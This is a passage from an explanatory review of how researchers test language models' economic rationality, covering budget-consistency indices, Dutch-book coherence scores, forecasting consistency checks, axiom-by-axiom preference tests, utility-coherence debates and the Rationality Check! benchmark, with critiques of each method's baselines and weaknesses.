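GARP is pass or fail, and one small slip in 25 purchases is enough to fail. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also due to Afriat, gives a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a shopper who satisfies GARP. The calculation shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent and counts only the baskets that fit within the smaller budget as rejected. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. At e = 0.9, the shopper's $10 budget shrinks to $9, but the rejected baskets cost only $8, so the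 contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the rejected baskets cost exactly as much as the budget and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first major application of a budget test to a language model. The team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods, 25 times in a row at different prices, in each of four domains. In the risk domain, the goods were payoffs that depended on chance. In the other three, they were money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The team repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all, and ran a parallel experiment with 347 people from a representative US sample.

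| Domain | Sets without a violation, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain, but only in the original format, which gave prices as "1 point = X units". Its scores fell when prices were written as "Y points = 1 unit", even though the budgets stayed the same, and when it had to pick from 11 listed divisions. People also became less consistent in some domains, but their scores fell less. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a decision maker of a particular age, gender, education or ethnicity made no difference.

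Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format, the model falls back on phrases common in its training data, such as "50-50 split". This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points evenly would act as if it were maximizing the product of the two quantities, and would therefore satisfy GARP. To get a low score, the model has to switch between rules.

A simple rule could also account for the high scores in the original format. The team fitted a utility function to GPT-3.5's choices in each of the four domains, and the functions are nearly the same. Each puts almost equal weight on the two goods and has a curvature close to that of a square root. A chooser with exactly equal weights and square-root curvature divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 2 units of meat or 3 of tomatoes, it puts 40 points on meat and 60 on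 tomatoes. GPT-3.5 could have earned nearly all of its score by always following this rule, whether the second good was tomatoes or a stranger's money. People distinguished between the domains. For example, they put a weight of 0.735 on their own payment against a stranger's, while GPT-3.5 put 0.512.

Newer models are less affected by changes of format. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the risk and social tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994, even when they had to choose from 21 options or make all 25 choices in one answer. The small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did well only in the standard format. Qwen's score on the risk tasks fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when all the choices were in one prompt.

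### How easy the test is to pass

A high score means little if a random chooser would get one too. On the two budgets for apples and rolls, a chooser contradicts itself only if it buys more of the pricier good than the cheaper one on both days. A random chooser that is equally likely to pick any point along each budget does this a third of the time on each day, so it contradicts itself only one time in nine and passes the test the rest of the time.

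With 25 budgets, 300 pairs of purchases could clash. Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on their budgets, and 99.9% of them violated GARP at least once. The test therefore almost always detects purely random choice, but it can't detect a fixed rule such as the even split, which passes every time.

Two goods also make the test simpler, because any contradiction shows up in some pair of purchases. With three or more goods, a shopper can be consistent in every pair and still have circular preferences across three purchases, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More goods give a model more ways to fail, although the even split would still pass.

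*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used degrees of agreement with five moral statements as the "goods". One statement, for example, was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 combinations of answers. A budget-like constraint on the combinations kept the model from giving its preferred answer to every statement. Seror then compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists. Only seven of 39 models passed by being more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected to pass by luck.

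These results may understate the models' consistency. The 100 combinations were a random sample of those allowed, so they might not have included the one a consistent model would have chosen from the full set. One of the seven models that passed was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which is another reason not to equate passing with good judgment.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that a CCEI of 0.8 does not mean wasting 20% of one's income, though many economists describe it that way. The description happens to fit the apples and rolls, since the model could have bought both baskets for $16 instead of $20 by buying each on the other day. But if the rejected basket had cost $5 on one day and $8 on the other, swapping the purchases would have saved $7 of the $20, or 35%, and the CCEI would still be 0.8. A contradiction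 takes two conflicting purchases, and the index depends only on the one where the rejected basket's price was closer to the amount spent.

Echenique also shows that the index can miss large differences between shoppers. In one example, Alice follows the same preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets of preferences every period. Both score 0.8. In another, the shopper with the less stable preferences gets the higher score.

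The score also depends on which budgets are used. One of Echenique's unstable shoppers gets about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and commits no violation on another pair that differs only in which good is cheap. Random choosers would do equally well on both pairs, so the usual check for power would not reveal the difference. There is also no agreed pass mark. The economist Hal Varian proposed 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because the number is familiar from statistics.

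One alternative is the money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. A trader who supplied the two baskets of apples and rolls at the lower prices would pay $16 and collect $20, gaining 20% of what the shopper spends. In the version with the $5 basket, the gain is 35%, so this index distinguishes two cases that the CCEI treats as equal. Chen and colleagues computed the CCEI, the money pump index and two other indices, and GPT-3.5 scored better than people on all four.

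### Experts who score worse

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that giving a model a profession can sharply reduce its consistency. Wen told OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist. The average CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 in two runs of a "basic" agent. Wen attributes the difference to specialists pursuing the priorities of their field, such as safety, at the expense of the overall budget.

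There are good reasons to doubt Wen's results. To score as low as 0.127, a shopper has to make contradictory purchases in which each rejected basket would have cost less than 13% of the budget. A biotechnologist who always put safety first would choose consistently and score close to 1. The comparisons are also odd. Wen gives GPT's average in the experiment of Chen and colleagues as 0.873, which is far below any of their main results. Wen also describes the basic agents both as versions of o1-mini and as simple decision rules.

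Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiment, tested occupations and other personas on four models. No persona changed the CCEI significantly. They did not test o1-mini, so both results could be right, but theirs is more credible evidence of the effect a persona usually has.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A similar test for beliefs uses bets instead of purchases. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 should consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, it should be willing to buy a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the model loses $0.20, or $0.10 per ticket, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

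The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities exactly when they fit a genuine probability distribution. The theorem has the same form as Afriat's, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to score language models with theorems of this kind. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

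L(p) = the maximum, over all sets of stakes, of the bettor's profit in the worst outcome

The stakes may add up to at most $1, and the bettor can take either side of each bet. The score is 0 for coherent probabilities and 0.1 for the two forecasts of rain. It also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest amount that any one probability moves. For the rain forecasts, moving both from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough.

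Other contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose a model says that the chance of rain is 0.7 in Boston, 0.6 in New York, and 0.2 in both. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but all three together are not, because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the chance of rain in both cities must be at least 0.3. A program finds the best set of bets and gives a score of about 0.033. The program finds every such contradiction among the stated probabilities, so nobody has to think of the right check in advance.

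### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

Tests of this kind are most useful when the truth will not be known for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks for forecasts of real events. In the simplest, the model estimates the probability that an event will happen and, in a separate query, the probability that it won't. Others use paraphrases, combinations of events ("A and B") and conditional probabilities ("B, if A happens").

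Paleka and colleagues' score is also a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market where the same pricing error earns more when prices are near 0 or 1. If one model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%, both totals are off by 10 points and Andrews's L(p) is 0.05 for each. Paleka and colleagues' score is about 0.01 for the first model and nearly 0.06 for the second. The larger penalty makes sense because the second model's 89% implies 11% for the opposite, so its answer of 1% could be wrong by a factor of eleven.

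A forecast fails a check if its score is at least 0.01. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on paraphrases. It was one of the best reasoning models at the time.

The team also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A combined measure of inconsistency correlated with this error at 0.62 on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For the check on opposites, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that contradicted themselves more about opposites tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions.

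Part of the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy exists because better models do better at both. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than MMLU did, but for a small set of forecasters.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. The team built a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. A model could also pass three of the ten checks, including the ones on opposites and paraphrases, by answering 50% to every question. Anyone training a model on these scores would have to guard against that.

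The team released 3,000 checks on 900 questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can score a model's answers for consistency today and for accuracy in a few years.

### One test for beliefs and preferences together

A model might state coherent probabilities and shop consistently, but fail to use those probabilities when it chooses. Andrews's third test is meant to catch this. It uses a condition that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. A chooser's bets meet the condition exactly when a single set of beliefs and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function for money can explain them all.

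Suppose a rain ticket pays $3 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays $3 if it does not. A model buys tickets twice, with the same weather forecast each time:

| | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Budget | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $1 | $2 | $10 | 2 rain, 4 dry |
| Second round | $2 | $1 | $20 | 8 rain, 4 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The second set of tickets would have cost $16 in the first round, more than the model had, so buying the first set doesn't show that the model preferred it to the second. But the model bought more dry tickets than rain tickets in the first round, when dry tickets cost twice as much, and more rain tickets than dry tickets in the second, when rain tickets cost twice as much. Unless the model is risk-seeking, the first choice makes sense only if it treats dry weather as at least twice as likely as rain, and the second only if it treats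 rain as at least twice as likely as dry weather, so no single estimate of the chance of rain can justify both.

The grade for this test, E, works like the CCEI. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e, and E is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In each round of the example, the model holds twice as many of one ticket as of the other. Multiplying the larger payoff by 0.5 makes the two payoffs equal, so E is 0.5, although the CCEI of the same purchases is 1.

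Andrews's procedure is the same for all three tests. A program generates the events, budgets or tickets, the model responds, and the program computes a penalty, which is L(p), 1 − CCEI or 1 − E. Since nobody has to supply correct answers, the program can generate new problems each time, and as many as computing resources allow. Andrews recommends random prices because they make it practically impossible for two bundles to cost exactly the same, and such ties can give a shopper a CCEI of 1 despite a violation. The model should also keep one role throughout a set of questions, because a cautious pensioner and a young trader can reasonably make different choices.

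The theorems are useful because they show that if a model's answers pass, some belief or utility function explains them all, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard. Passing a benchmark that checks only a selection of principles, as STEER does, doesn't guarantee this. However, the theorems' guarantee covers only the answers the model gave, and the model may contradict itself on the next question.

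Andrews's paper is a proposal and contains no model scores. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no published results from the joint test on language models. The test's standard is also debatable, because it counts any systematic preference for known odds over unknown ones as a violation, and some people consider that preference sensible when a great deal is uncertain.

### The same preference in two forms

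The questions in the budget experiments all have the same form, but people who use a model to represent their preferences may ask questions in several forms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both flights cost the same, the second should need a $100 discount to be equally attractive, and the model should give that number when asked for the discount directly.

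Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put both kinds of question to six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They looked for the set of dollar values, one per item, that best fit all of a model's average answers, without assuming which features should matter. Even the best fit left large inconsistencies, mostly between answers to the two kinds of question. Averaging over repeated answers rules out random variation as the cause. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller whichever flight they take, which is reasonable for small differences in price.

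In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that twelve models ranked investment portfolios with almost perfect consistency. But how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another could still change when the options were reordered or a clearly worse option was added.

### Consistent choices and bad goals

The main objection to all of these tests is that a model can pass them with terrible preferences. A model that spends its whole budget on meat in every round has a CCEI of 1, even if it is shopping for a vegetarian, because its choices maximize the amount of meat.

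To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply buying one good, Chen and colleagues tested whether it bought relatively less of a good when the price rose. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. This test may not rule out the all-meat shopper. The calculation breaks down when one quantity is zero, so the team adjusted such choices by 0.1% of the budget. If that means moving 0.1% of the spending to tomatoes, the all-meat shopper would get a correlation of −1. The fitted utility functions are better evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't just buying one good, since they put almost equal weight on both.

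Andrews accepts the objection and recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other ways of judging and training a model. Consistency is necessary for rationality in the economist's sense, so a failure is informative even though a pass proves little. A model that fails GARP by a wide margin is not pursuing any fixed goal, good or bad, with its purchases, and a trader could exploit it. If a model passes, researchers can estimate what it is maximizing and decide whether that is acceptable. GPT-3.5 valued a stranger's money almost as much as its own, which might suit a charity but not someone who wants help with their savings.

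## Lottery and preference tests: checking the axioms of choice directly

Some researchers test the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms one at a time by asking a model which of two options it prefers. They do this because a low score on a budget test does not show which principle of rational choice the model broke. The options don't need prices, so they can be anything, including lotteries and lies.

### A test for each axiom

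In *Sparks of Rationality*, Ala Tak and colleagues built a separate test for each of the four axioms. The model answers A, B or "Indifferent".

- *Completeness.* The model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then answers again with the options swapped. It fails if it calls them incomparable or if its choice depends on the order.
- *Transitivity.* The model compares three options two at a time. In one triple they are a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, and a silence that costs a life. The model fails if its preferences form a circle.
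- *Continuity.* The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The program raises p from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The model should switch from the sure money to the gamble once and never switch back.
- *Independence.* The model's preference between two lotteries should survive when the program mixes the same third lottery into both. Mixing in $10, for example, turns a choice between $30 and $20 into a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

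The continuity and independence prompts tell the model to maximize money, because the researchers have to know in advance which lottery is better. The completeness and transitivity prompts usually don't specify a goal.

The continuity and independence tests can miss violations of the axioms they are meant to check. A person who refuses a gamble with any chance of ending up with $10 violates continuity, but would still pass the test by switching exactly once, between 95% and 100%. The test mainly catches erratic answers, such as taking the gamble at 60% and refusing it at 65%. The independence example could not catch the Allais pattern. Its first option is at least as good as the second whatever happens, so only a model that misread the question would get it wrong.

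### What random answers would score

Three options give three pairwise comparisons with two possible answers each, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. Only two violate transitivity, the cycle that prefers A over B, B over C and C over A, and its reverse. A model that answered every comparison at random would therefore satisfy transitivity on 75% of triples, so a score of 80% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

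Allowing "Indifferent" as an answer raises the number of patterns to 27. Thirteen of them fit a ranking that allows ties, so random answers would pass 48% of the time. If only complete circles count as failures, 25 patterns pass, and the rate would rise to 93%.

Longer lists are much harder to rank consistently by luck. If a coin flip decides each pair of options, the chance of avoiding any cycle (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) is 37.5% for four options, 12% for five, and 0.24% for seven.

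A model can also ignore the content of the options without choosing at random, for example by always picking the first one listed. Such a model fails every completeness question, but its transitivity score depends on how the researchers ordered the options in each pair. If the pairs are "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C", it looks transitive. If the last pair is "C or A" instead, its choices always form a circle. In the published triple about lying and silence, a model that always picked the first option would pass, as would one that always picked the second.

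The baselines for the other axioms also differ. Coin flips between two options would pass half of the completeness and independence questions, but would almost never produce exactly one switch across 21 continuity questions. An overall compliance rate that pools the four axioms is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

### Reasoning on and off

Tak and colleagues found that models across several families and sizes complied with the axioms more often when they could reason before answering. Their conclusion that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded" is too strong. Their detailed results come mostly from open models with four to eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, chose almost perfectly consistently in the budget experiments of Wang and colleagues.

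A model's answer also sometimes contradicts its written reasoning. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered with the $30.

A further set of questions measured attitudes to risk without giving the model a goal. Each offered a choice between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble whose average payout was within 15% of that amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average payout. It took the stated probabilities nearly at face value and weighed losses about as heavily as gains. Without reasoning, several models' choices barely depended on which option paid more.

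The same models strongly avoided unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, another held 50 in unspecified proportions, and drawing red from the chosen urn paid $30. Most models picked the urn with known odds nearly every time, far more often than people do. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B largely followed the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem neutral.

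Even if ambiguity aversion is irrational, this design cannot show that a model has it. Only red wins, so a model that suspects the unknown urn contains fewer red balls has a reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. Offering the same bet on black would separate the two explanations, because the unknown urn cannot contain both fewer red balls and fewer black balls than the known urn.

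Another result in *Sparks of Rationality* is an inconsistency that none of the four axiom tests would catch. On average, Qwen3-4B would pay up to $7.89 for small items such as a mug or a notebook, but would sell the same items for as little as $5.17. This is the reverse of the endowment effect, and it would let a trader use the model as a money pump. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that models trained to be helpful may be reluctant to ask for a high price.

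### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested a similar list of conditions on models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. Each question describes two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. The researchers could read the probability of each letter directly for the seven open models, but relied mostly on repeated answers for the five closed ones.

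| Condition | What the model has to do | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | change its preference somewhere along a gradual path from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | rank three portfolios without a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
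| Reflexivity | be equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Completeness here is a different property from completeness in the test with swapped options. A model that always picked the first letter would score 1.000 on this measure.

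The paper's text gives the range for transitivity as 0.957 to 1.000, but its table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. The chance baseline is 50% rather than 75%, because Buchanan and Foster score a triple only if the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then check whether the third answer agrees. A score of 0.857 is therefore about 71% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and 0.957 is about 91%.

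#### The pull of the first option

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. A score of 0.088, for example, means the model picked the same letter about 96% of the time when the two portfolios were identical. All the open models except Gemma 4 leaned toward the first option, though Qwen 3 8B leaned toward the second on a different selection of portfolios.

Data in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their claim that this bias has no economic consequence, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same letter before and after the two portfolios swapped places, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of the pairs that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and in 42% of the pairs designed to be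 equally attractive.

Prompting four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the bias, even relative to how strongly they preferred the better portfolio. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios rose from about 54% to 93%. *Sparks of Rationality*, by contrast, found a benefit from reasoning. The difference may be that an instruction to explain an answer works less well than the training that reasoning models receive.

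#### A worse option that changes the odds

Buchanan and Foster call independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest of the six conditions, but 11 of the 12 models score lower on reflexivity. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.

Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. A change of that size would give a model that was evenly split between two portfolios a 94% chance of choosing one of them, but it would hardly affect the choices of a model that already preferred one by 1,000 to 1. The measure treats the two cases alike, so it can penalize a model for having strong preferences. A model that always chose at random would get a perfect score of 1 on this condition and on reflexivity.

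The paper contains good evidence of this problem, because models with stronger preferences scored lower for irrelevant alternatives. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to have the same attitude to risk but to express it with a strength of 1, 2 or 4, scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score of the twelve models, 0.920, and the weakest preferences.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. According to the fitted utility functions, Qwen 3 8B would choose a portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation over one with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 8B would choose the second portfolio. Both models could pass every test in the table despite this difference.

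### Do larger models have more coherent values?

These tests are also part of a dispute about whether language models have values of their own. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, uses forced choices between 510 outcomes in 30 categories, from personal finances to global politics. The team found that the choices fit a utility function well, and fit it better in larger, more capable models. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an issue of the center's AI Safety Newsletter, presents this as a challenge to the view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data.

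Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. The objection is weaker for a large set of outcomes, because a utility function would fit random choices among hundreds of outcomes badly. But even a good fit does not show what the model would choose if one of the outcomes were slightly better.

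#### Seven versions of one outcome

Suppose a model prefers an average generator to a new bicycle, and an excellent generator to the average one. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. If it picks the bicycle instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi and colleagues turned this idea into a test using a subset of Mazeika's outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a "ladder" of seven. People revised the ladders that had obvious flaws, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each step was a real improvement. The team kept 100 of 146 ladders. They then paired every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, reversing the order in half of the trials.

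Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a series of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 series in which the win rate never falls.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
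| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These models could identify the better version of an outcome. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 picked it in 99.4% of direct comparisons between two versions. The contradictions appeared only when it compared each version with something else.

Larger models did not consistently score higher, contrary to what *Utility Engineering* would suggest. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes values more coherent. They did not test this, and the even smaller Nano did no better than the full model. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

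#### How strict the ladder test is

The ladder test is much harder to pass than a test of triples. A model fails a series if its win rate drops even from 10 in 20 to 9 in 20, and a model that chose at random would pass less than 1% of the time. Each series has six steps. If each step were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, GPT-5.4-Mini's 74.3% pass rate would mean it got about 95% of steps right, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% would mean about 91%.

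Another measure confirms that most of the falls were small. For each set of win rates, the team fitted the closest series that never falls. These series accounted for 93% of the variation on average. Ajayi and colleagues argue that a coherent chooser should still score close to 100%, but they acknowledge that some of the failures may be slips in comparing versions that the model could barely tell apart.

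The test is too lenient when a model rejects all seven versions every time, because a flat series counts as a pass. Rejecting every version may be sensible, for instance if the alternative is saving a thousand lives, but it doesn't show how the model responds to improvements. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of its series, but only 58.0% had a statistically reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Flat series do not explain Mini's lead over GPT-5.4, because a trend was more common in Mini's series (70.0%) than in GPT-5.4's (66.3%).

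### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity on seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and the avoidance of physical harm. In each question, a model read about two violations and picked the worse one. The team made six blocks of questions, ranging from severe to mild violations, and presented each block in two orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of choices. The models answered without reasoning, and the team used the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers repeatedly.

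A model that picks one option 70% of the time does not simply prefer it or not, so the team used three standards for what transitivity means:

- *Weak utility.* One ranking of the principles predicts the more likely answer to every pair. 36 of the 60 sets met this standard.
- *High certainty.* One ranking does so, and the model follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair. Eight sets met this standard, six of them from GPT-5.2.
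- *Random utility.* The model may switch between rankings, as long as each of them is transitive. Thirteen sets met this standard.

A 60% pass rate on the weakest standard is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided which answer was more likely for each pair, only about 0.24% of sets would pass.

But a model could pass with a perfect ranking just by always picking the first option, if the questions list the principles in a fixed sequence. Reversing the options would then reverse the ranking. When the options were reversed, the ranking, or the violations of it, changed in 26 of the 30 blocks. GPT-5.2 was stable in three of its six blocks, DeepSeek in one, and Llama 4, Gemini and Grok in none. In one of Grok's blocks, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second-least serious. Wasson and colleagues do not treat changes between blocks as a fault,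 since the blocks describe different acts.

When the team averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models now met both the weak-utility and random-utility standards. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Yet Gemini had not met the random-utility standard in any of its individual sets.

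A small example with three principles illustrates how averaging can create an order that was never there. The percentages are the chance that the model gives each answer:

| | Harm is worse than unfairness | Unfairness is worse than disloyalty | Harm is worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

In the first set, the more likely answers rank harm above unfairness, unfairness above disloyalty, and disloyalty above harm, which forms a cycle. The second set forms the reverse cycle. Averaging the two sets gives a ranking of the three with no cycle.

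The first set also fails the random-utility standard. If the model ranks harm above unfairness 90% of the time and unfairness above disloyalty 70% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 60% of the time. Transitivity then requires the model to rank harm above disloyalty at least 60% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. A model with a very clear ranking can also fail this standard if it is applied exactly. Probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% violate it, because the last would have to be at least 98%.

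### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers handled the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster removed any constant preference for one position by combining the answers from both orders before they checked for circular preferences. Wasson and colleagues checked each order separately. Combining the orders is reasonable for finding out whether a model has an underlying ranking, but a user who asks a question once gets an answer that includes the effect of position.

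Circles are rare when one option is far better than another and more common when the options are close, because small disturbances then decide more of the answers. A set of 510 outcomes from 30 categories contains many pairs in which one outcome is far better. The ladders change an outcome in small steps, so a model that is nearly undecided about a comparison has several chances to give inconsistent answers. Large models could therefore rank very different outcomes consistently and similar ones erratically, in which case both *Utility Engineering* and Ajayi and colleagues would be right about the choices they studied.

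On the more forgiving measure, which tolerates small falls, the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning rank in the same order as on the ladder test, with Mini at 0.932, the full model at 0.880 and Nano at 0.853. The strictness of the ladder test therefore does not explain the dispute about size. However, three models from one family are a small sample, and distillation makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training.

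## Rationality Check!: human questionnaires and games given to models

Psychologists and economists have tested people's rationality for decades with questionnaires, puzzles and games. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several dozen of these published tests to 20 language models instead of generating new questions. Human scores already exist for nearly all of the tests, so the team could compare models with people, a comparison that STEER lacks. However, the models may have memorized some of the answers.

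| Field | Examples | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | self-reflection, control of emotions, need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) | describing oneself as reflective, controlled and fond of thinking |
| Cognitive science | logic puzzles, scientific reasoning, hindsight bias | mostly right answers |
| Decision-making | decision style, framing effect | a rational style and few biases |
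| Economics | attitude to risk, patience, sunk costs | caution, patience and few biases |
| Game theory | auctions, prisoner's dilemma | playing the Nash equilibrium |
| Collective rationality | coordination games, group answers to exam questions | high joint payoffs and right answers |

### From answers to scores

Rationality Check! converts every result to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most rational. For a puzzle, the score is the share of right answers. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model has to work out how long the patch took to cover half the lake. The right answer is 47 days, though 24 is tempting.

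On questionnaires, the model rates its agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and Rationality Check! rescales the average rating. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 5 would normally become (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8.

Scores in game theory depend on how close a model comes to the equilibrium. In the "beauty contest", two players each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two thirds of the average wins. A player who names n scores (100 − n) / 100, so GPT-4o's score of 0.74 corresponds to an average choice of 26. This standard is fair because the lower number always wins, so a player who names 0 can never lose.

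A field's overall score is the plain average of its test scores, regardless of how many questions each test has. In cognitive science, a deduction test with 100 questions counts as much as a test for the illusion of control that apparently has only two, since models score 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. One answer on the shorter test changes the average of the 17 tests by about 0.03, more than the gap between the highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3 (0.79), and OpenAI's o1 (0.77).

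### Models and people

These are some of the scores in cognitive science:

| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions such as the lily pads | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding the odd group of letters | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

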